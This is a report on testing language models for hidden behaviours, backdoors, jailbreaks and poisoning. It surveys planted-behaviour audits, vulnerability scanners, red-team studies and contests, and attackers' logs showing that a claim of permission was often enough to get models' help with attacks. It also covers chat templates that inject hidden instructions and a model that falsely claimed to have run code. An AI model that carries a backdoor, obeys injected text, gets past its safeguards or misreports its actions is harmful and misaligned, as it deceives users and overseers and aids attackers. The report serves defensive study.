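In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this concern by planting three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by seven methods. They adjusted the training so that each behaviour was about equally strong across methods. Four white-box tools still found the behaviours much more easily with some methods than with others. The tools often did worse when the researchers worked the behaviour into the model's original preference training, which is closer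 to how a real one might arise. The tools usually did much worse on models that had learned the behaviour from another model's outputs.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with planted decision rules and found that the training had damaged them. The models kept 85.7 per cent of the original model's score for chat quality, and their written reasoning looked unnatural. After the models were retrained by a gentler method, one white-box tool improved most on those that had recovered the most general ability. The same tool worked better on the less damaged of 19 models from the *Lottery* experiments. A planted behaviour may therefore be unrealistically easy or hard to find, so adjusting AuditBench's success rates in one direction would not correct them.

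Training may damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. In an early version of AuditBench, a mistake in the training data made some models continue past their own reply and invent the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts they scanned, almost all from KTO-trained models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Had they not caught the fault, an agent could have reported it and been marked wrong.

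Agents also find behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's automated red-teaming agent found several in Claude 4, and Petri found the misplaced whistleblowing. These discoveries show that the methods work outside tests with planted behaviours, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many other behaviours the agents missed.

A better comparison needs a real behaviour already established by other means. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a different kind of test. Ten prompting attacks had failed to distinguish five models with planted behaviours from clean controls. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model briefly on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, allowing only a small fraction p of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the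 behaviour should be able to learn to show it openly with fewer weight changes. Their measure is R = e_p/e_1, where e_p is the score for the behaviour after this restricted training and e_1 is the score when all the trainable weights can change.

The method separated the planted models from their controls and also worked on a naturally arising fault. An earlier large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the weights free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This result comes from only one model, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The tester must also supply examples of the suspected behaviour, so the method can check behaviours that an investigator agent has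 shortlisted but cannot identify them itself.

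## Tests and records from deployed systems

Organisations that run a chatbot rarely have a clean control model or a team of auditors, so many start with a ready-made scanner. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) describes a typical case in which a company has built an internal chatbot on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and its security team asks whether anybody has checked it for jailbreaks.

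### A scan with garak

Garak is a free scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA. According to its documentation, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it has more than 190 probes, each sending prompts meant to expose one kind of weakness.

To scan its chatbot, the appliance company first chooses what garak will test. If it connects garak to the finished application, the results reflect the model, its standing instructions and its filters together. It can also scan the model alone. The difference between the two results shows roughly how much the outer guardrails contribute.

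Garak runs every active probe unless the tester selects specific ones. The probes cover, among other things, jailbreaks, leaks of private data, harmful content, invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in material the model reads. Some probes send a fixed list of prompts, while others adapt their prompts to the model's replies. The tester can also have garak paraphrase or translate the prompts before sending them. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, garak collects five replies to each prompt by default.

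Each probe comes with one or more detectors, which check the replies for the failure that the probe is designed to cause. The final report has a row for each pair of probe and detector. A row ending in 840/840 means all 840 replies passed. If any reply failed, garak marks the row as a failure and gives the failure rate, so one bad reply in 840 gets the same label as 800. A separate log lists the attempts that the detectors flagged as failures, and the company should read some of these because detectors can be wrong.

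The default settings produce 840 replies from only 168 prompts. If all 168 prompts give clean results, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 1.8 per cent on the failure rate for prompts like those in the probe. In the documentation's example, ChatGPT failed one family of probes much more often than an older GPT-3 model did, so a good result on an earlier model doesn't guarantee a good result on a newer one.

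PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, provides a connection to the target, an attacker model, ways of altering prompts, and a scorer, which the tester combines in a program. It suits long conversations and unusual systems but takes more skill than running a scan. With Promptfoo, the tester describes the application in a configuration file and the tool generates tests to fit it. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier*, an investment analysis, reports that Promptfoo's free plan includes vulnerability scanning and 10,000 red-team probes a month, while customers pay for shared dashboards and continuous monitoring. The appliance company could use garak for a quick check against known weaknesses, Promptfoo to repeat tests whenever it changes the chatbot, and PyRIT to investigate one suspected weakness over many turns.

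None of NVIDIA's example probe categories tests for poisoned training data. A scan might still find a backdoor whose trigger is a common word or topic, but only if a detector recognises the planted behaviour. The appliance company would probably have to write its own detector for German replies, which garak allows. It could also write a probe that inserts phrases from the suspicious message into ordinary questions, so that the scanner performs a version of ToxScreen's token look-up.

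Scans can also provide indirect evidence. If the company runs the same probes on a base model and a supplier's fine-tuned version, it may find that the fine-tuned model refuses far less often. As with the ToxScreen models, such broad weakness is a warning sign but doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Without a suspect phrase or a model for comparison, a clean scan is almost no evidence against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

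### Official guidance and law

A scanner runs only the tests its developers thought of, so official guidance mostly covers the work around the scan. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) comes from OWASP, a non-profit group best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. It covers models, applications and agents, and divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It also calls for reproducible findings. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, announced in July that it was open for public comment, and OWASP's page for version 1.0 is dated 20 October.

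A garak scan belongs mainly to the exploitation phase. The earlier phases matter more for poisoning, because that is when a tester would ask who supplied the model and who could write to its training data. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* similarly puts setting objectives, understanding the system and identifying likely threats before any attack scenario. A company that skips these steps will test for what the scanner covers and may never ask about the training data.

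NIST has two relevant documents, both voluntary. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists suggested actions for managing risk, including red teaming to assess resistance to attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning. It notes that AI-led red teaming can cost less than using human testers alone and that each may be better at finding different harms, which agrees with what Perez and colleagues found in 2022. The second document, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, describes the attacks and known defences in more detail but does not set a test that a model must pass.

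Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, attacks on pretrained components and inputs designed to make the model fail. The article sets no pass mark for resisting data poisoning or adversarial prompts, but it treats them as separate problems, so a scan for jailbreaks would not by itself deal with both.

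These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A support chatbot for kettles is very unlikely to count as high-risk. The developer of the underlying model may have other duties, because since August 2025 the Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.

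In the United States, most testing of this kind remains private or voluntary. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, objects that developers measure safety against their own standards and need not publish the results. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and to develop a classified method for measuring their cyber abilities. Agreements between the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the major laboratories cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Classified tests may make models safer, but outsiders cannot check them, so the public evidence comes largely from developers and from companies that sell testing.

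### Tests of released models

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports one of the larger recent comparisons, a test of six models in September 2026. Its publisher, Scale AI, does red teaming for AI laboratories, businesses and governments. People wrote 1,849 prompts asking for help with computer attacks, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

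The worst result, 44 per cent, came from an open-weight model that Scale describes as the leading one. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two stayed under 1 per cent, or at most 18 of the 1,849 prompts. The sampling error on the 44 per cent is about two percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap. That rate comes from a single open-weight model and does not show how open-weight models behave in general.

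The judge is a larger source of uncertainty. It can have raised very few false alarms on the two best models, because more would have pushed their violation rates above 1 per cent. It could still have missed real violations, and it may have made different errors on the open-weight model. Scale also has a commercial interest in findings that show a need for testing, and some of its clients may have made the models it tested. Neither the possible judging errors nor Scale's commercial interests are a reason to dismiss a difference of more than 40 percentage points, but a buyer choosing between two closed models should want human labels for each.

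A model could score zero on this test by refusing every question about security, so Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They rate the request before they read the reply, and separately rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. The same working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, has studied wrongful refusals using 2,390 real prompts, all legitimate, from students defending computer networks in a competition.

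Tests that use single messages probably understate what a persistent attacker could get. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested open-weight models with both single messages and longer conversations. The gap in attack success rates between the two was widest for models whose developers had concentrated on capability, such as Llama, and narrower for Google's small Gemma 3 model. The paper infers that developers' priorities affect resistance to jailbreaks, which is plausible, although the models differed in many other ways.

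Checking only the final answer can also miss failures. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, ran adaptive automated attacks on open-weight models and read their written reasoning as well as their answers. Some models wrote the secret or forbidden content in their reasoning and then gave an acceptable answer, so they would have passed a standard benchmark. This matters if users or other programs can read the reasoning. An independent repeat would be useful, because Ubicloud used Claude Opus 4.8 both as the comparison model and to help run and write up the study, and because it recommends adding a guardrail layer.

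Weak guardrails matter more when the model is capable. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. People who download such a model can also run it without any outside filter, so the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies already downloaded.

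AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, described universal jailbreaks for every system AISI had tested. But the expert time needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This trend agrees with the laboratory results on newer targets. Expert time also measures how much work an attacker has to do, which a success rate does not.

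### What developers publish about their own guardrails

Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. In the outside study, automated attacks succeeded on 8.8 per cent of harmful intents against the same model. The two results are compatible because the study counted individual failures of many kinds, whereas Anthropic's statement concerns only the most serious class of jailbreak.

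According to the card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, and it expects the filters to keep blocking some harmless requests. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters did at launch but are more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5. On Anthropic's standard safety evaluations, Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5.

A test result also applies only to the configuration tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. An attack success rate would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the testers used.

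Guardrails can change after release. A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls in 2026, and the model returned around the start of July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in over 99 per cent of cases. This is a strong result against a known attack, but it doesn't measure resistance to other attacks. Even a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt adds up over repeated attempts, although a provider may notice an account that keeps triggering the filter.

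Developers publish much less about backdoors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment to be low, and that category would presumably include a planted loyalty. The limitations it lists include misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and is harder to find than Anthropic expects, a description that fits a backdoor. The judgement rests on an argument with many parts, including how the company trains and monitors its models, and a success rate from a prompting test could not replace that argument.

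### A public contest for agents

Contests bring in attackers the developer did not choose. Gray Swan, which tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, relaunched its public contest platform on 20 October 2026. It opened its largest competition yet at the same time, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Contestants attacked agents through *indirect prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in a web page or other material that an agent will read during a task. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

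This differs from persuading a chatbot to answer a forbidden question because the agent's user may be innocent and the harm lies in what the agent does. Public tests of this kind are valuable because the companies sponsoring them are deploying such agents, and few outsiders have a safe environment in which to attack one. The contest rules require a person to direct each AI agent that a contestant uses, so the results will measure what people can do with AI rather than what an attacker model could do alone.

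Kahn also reports that Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, remembers contestants in the first contest, in September 2024, jailbreaking open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants usually succeeded within about a day. Fredrikson considers today's models substantially more robust and adds that fewer people now have the skill to attack them. The most successful contestant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

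If fewer people can find flaws, a drop in reported flaws may partly reflect a shortage of testers. Gray Swan is trying to train more testers through beginners' challenges and certificates. Its public platform uses only models with their guardrails in place, but some private contests use models without them. Reports of contest results therefore need the same configuration details as system cards.

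### Logs from real attackers

Unlike contestants, who try hard because they want to win a prize, criminals only need something that works. Some have left records of what they tried in the prompt logs that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor save on users' machines. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by Cisco's Talos security researchers in August 2026, draws on such logs from attackers' own computers and servers.

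Talos found that guardrails gave little protection and that most attackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques, usually by claiming to have permission, which the models could not check. This suggests that many laboratory jailbreaks are more elaborate than an attacker needs for cyber work. It also points to a weakness that better detection of strange prompts would not fix, since a security professional may truthfully make the same claim. Oathout and colleagues grade a request by what the user asks for, regardless of who the user claims to be. But a model that refused everyone without written proof would also turn away many defenders.

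The logs also contain refusals. One model refused to test a company's systems without proof of authorisation. Another declined to run an attack program against a live website, although a brief claim of ownership had been enough in other conversations with the same user. A model that had helped someone build tools for flooding websites with traffic began to object once the purpose became clearer, but by then the basic tools existed. In another case, the model kept refusing and the attacker switched to one without guardrails, which did the work. A refusal by one provider gives less protection when attackers can download a capable open-weight model.

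Talos's sample depends on attackers' mistakes, which limits what these cases can show. The Beers with Talos podcast episode *I Pay You $200 a Month!* mentions accidental leaks of attackers' infrastructure as one subject of the research. The sample therefore probably omits careful attackers and anyone who used only a chat window that leaves no log on the machine. People who gave up after a refusal probably built no servers or tools for a researcher to find. The sample would then overrepresent guardrail failures, even if Talos described every case correctly.

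Talos calls its collection "significant" but does not give its size or a refusal rate. A single rate would be hard to define because counting by operation, session or action would give very different results. One operation left 64 sessions with more than 500 commands, while another left two sessions with more than 4,200 actions by the AI assistant. Some records are also incomplete. For one attacker, Talos recovered the instruction files and the finished tools but no conversation, so nobody can tell how often the model objected.

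In some cases it is unclear whether a guardrail failed, because Talos says it often could not tell whether someone was testing a system for a client or only claiming to be in order to get help. If the work was authorised, the model was right to assist. The logs are good evidence that simple claims can work on deployed models and that real attackers rely on them. The logs can't show what share of malicious requests succeed.

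AI providers see different evidence of the same activity. Google reports that state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China use AI at every stage of their operations, and describes a suspected Chinese group that used Gemini for several stages of one intrusion. Oathout and colleagues recount Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, with AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A provider can see requests its model refused, which Talos may not, but only on its own service and for accounts it has identified as malicious. If providers published refusal rates for those accounts, they would fill part of the gap the logs leave.

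### Poisoned models in circulation

There are confirmed attacks through downloaded models, but the best-documented ones did not poison training data. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model collections on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, on 26 November 2026. The scan covered GGUF files, a common format for running models on one's own computer, and found five malicious models from two attackers, with 2,428 downloads in total. There may be fewer victims than the 2,400+ in the title, because one person can download a model several times and may never run it.

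The tampering was outside the weights. Every GGUF file contains a *chat template*, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The attackers changed the templates to add instructions the user never saw. One attacker also hid a malicious program in the unused space at the end of the files. Düzgün's tool can remove the additions without changing the weights. Dobler (2026) reports in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that Hugging Face has since blocked all five models.

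In one attacker's models, the hidden instructions appeared only after a certain phrase. To a user, this would look like a backdoor with a trigger, although nobody had trained the model to behave that way. If the appliance company downloaded its chatbot's model from a stranger, there is therefore a fourth possible explanation for the German reply, which is that it came from the template. This is by far the easiest explanation to check, because the company can compare the template with the original developer's version, or replace it and send the message again.

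ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation of another recent case by the security company JFrog. An AI agent had published fake models whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 collections on the day they appeared, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Public counts of "malicious models" often refer to harmful code of this kind, not backdoors in the weights.

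There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which an outsider's poisoned data put a backdoor in a widely used commercial language model. Vectra AI's web page *Data poisoning* states that none of the analyst reports or surveys it checked gives a figure for how often data poisoning happens. Vectra sells security products, so it would have good reason to publish such a figure if it had one.

### Demonstrations, campaigns and suspicions

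Researchers demonstrated several of these attacks before anyone saw them in use. Düzgün notes that the security company Pillar Security showed how to hide instructions in chat templates in July 2025, more than a year before the malicious models of November 2026. A later laboratory study tested the method on 18 models. These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, as the poisoning experiments do for training data, but they should not count as incidents.

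The case most often cited as real poisoning is harder to classify. In *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), the security researcher Figueroa and the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claim to have influenced a released model through text placed on the public internet. A related claim concerned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that some observers attributed the Qwen case to poisoned training data. Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched text that Pliny had put online months earlier.

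If that description is right, the Qwen case was indirect prompt injection, the type of attack used in Gray Swan's contest, meaning the model read the planted text while answering and its weights never changed. A tester could check this by repeating the request with the search tool switched off. If the behaviour disappeared, training was probably not the cause. If it remained, the planted text might have reached the training data, but the tester would still have to rule out an ordinary jailbreak.

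The other well-known suspected case involves xAI's Grok 4. Lakera, an AI security company, reports that a short phrase was enough to remove the model's guardrails, and says the likely cause was the many jailbreak prompts people had posted on the social network X. This is a reasonable guess, because a model trained on text where a phrase appears beside thousands of jailbreaks might associate the phrase with compliance. Confirming it would require the training data or a version of the model trained without those posts. Even if confirmed, it might not be data poisoning in the strict sense, because people may have posted the jailbreaks for each other to read without intending a model to learn from them.

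Some people deliberately plant text to poison training data. Poison Fountain, a project that *The Register* covered in January 2026, asks website owners to serve corrupted text to the programs that collect training data. Such a campaign is public evidence of intent and perhaps of effort. Showing an effect would require finding a specific planted behaviour in a released model, and text meant only to make training data worse may leave no recognisable behaviour.

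Commercial poisoning may be more common than either kind of activism. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, describes a covert trade in China in inserting false data and backdoors into large models. The summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view, so it is weak evidence for any particular backdoor. It could also cover several practices, because some definitions of data poisoning extend beyond training data. Vectra AI, for instance, includes corrupted search indexes and corrupted material that agents read. A company that fills the web with praise for its own products might change a chatbot's recommendations through search alone. Counts of poisoning incidents will be much higher under this definition than under one limited to training.

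### Why few reports are weak evidence

The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence that no deployed models are poisoned if someone would be likely to discover and publish such a case. Suppose 20 poisoned models are in use and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of becoming publicly known. The probability of no reports is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, so the lack of reports lowers the odds that there are 20 poisoned models rather than none by only a third. If the chance of discovery were 20 per cent, the probability of no reports would be about 1 per cent, and their absence would be strong evidence. Nobody has measured the actual chance of discovery, but there are several reasons to think it is low.

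Few people are checking deployed models in ways that would find a backdoor in the weights. The scan of Hugging Face examined templates and hidden data in files, so it would have missed one. Scans and audits that rely on prompts are also likely to miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

A user who sets off a trigger by accident may not recognise it. The appliance company's customer saw one odd reply, which could equally have come from a gap in the training or from a jailbreak. Most people would ignore it and ask again. If they reported it, the developer might train the behaviour away without investigating its source, and the cause would never become public.

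Poisoning is also hard to confirm. The strongest proof would come from comparison with a control model trained on clean data, but outsiders usually have neither the data nor the money to train one, and the developer has little reason to disclose that its training data was poisoned. An attacker may avoid discovery by using the trigger rarely or waiting for a valuable target.

A better argument that poisoning really is uncommon is that attackers have easier methods. The people behind the malicious GGUF files changed a template in an existing model, which required no training. The attackers in Talos's logs mostly asked for help and got it. Planting a backdoor in a commercial model takes patience, and an outsider cannot know whether the planted text will survive filtering and later training. It would suit someone who wanted lasting, hidden influence over a model that many people trust, and there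 are probably far fewer such attackers than ordinary thieves.

A large search of model weights would be more informative than waiting for reports. Researchers could run something like Microsoft's scanner on the most popular downloadable models, particularly fine-tuned ones from unknown publishers. The main difficulty would be false alarms. Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate across every collection on Hugging Face would produce more than 32,000 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each by another method.
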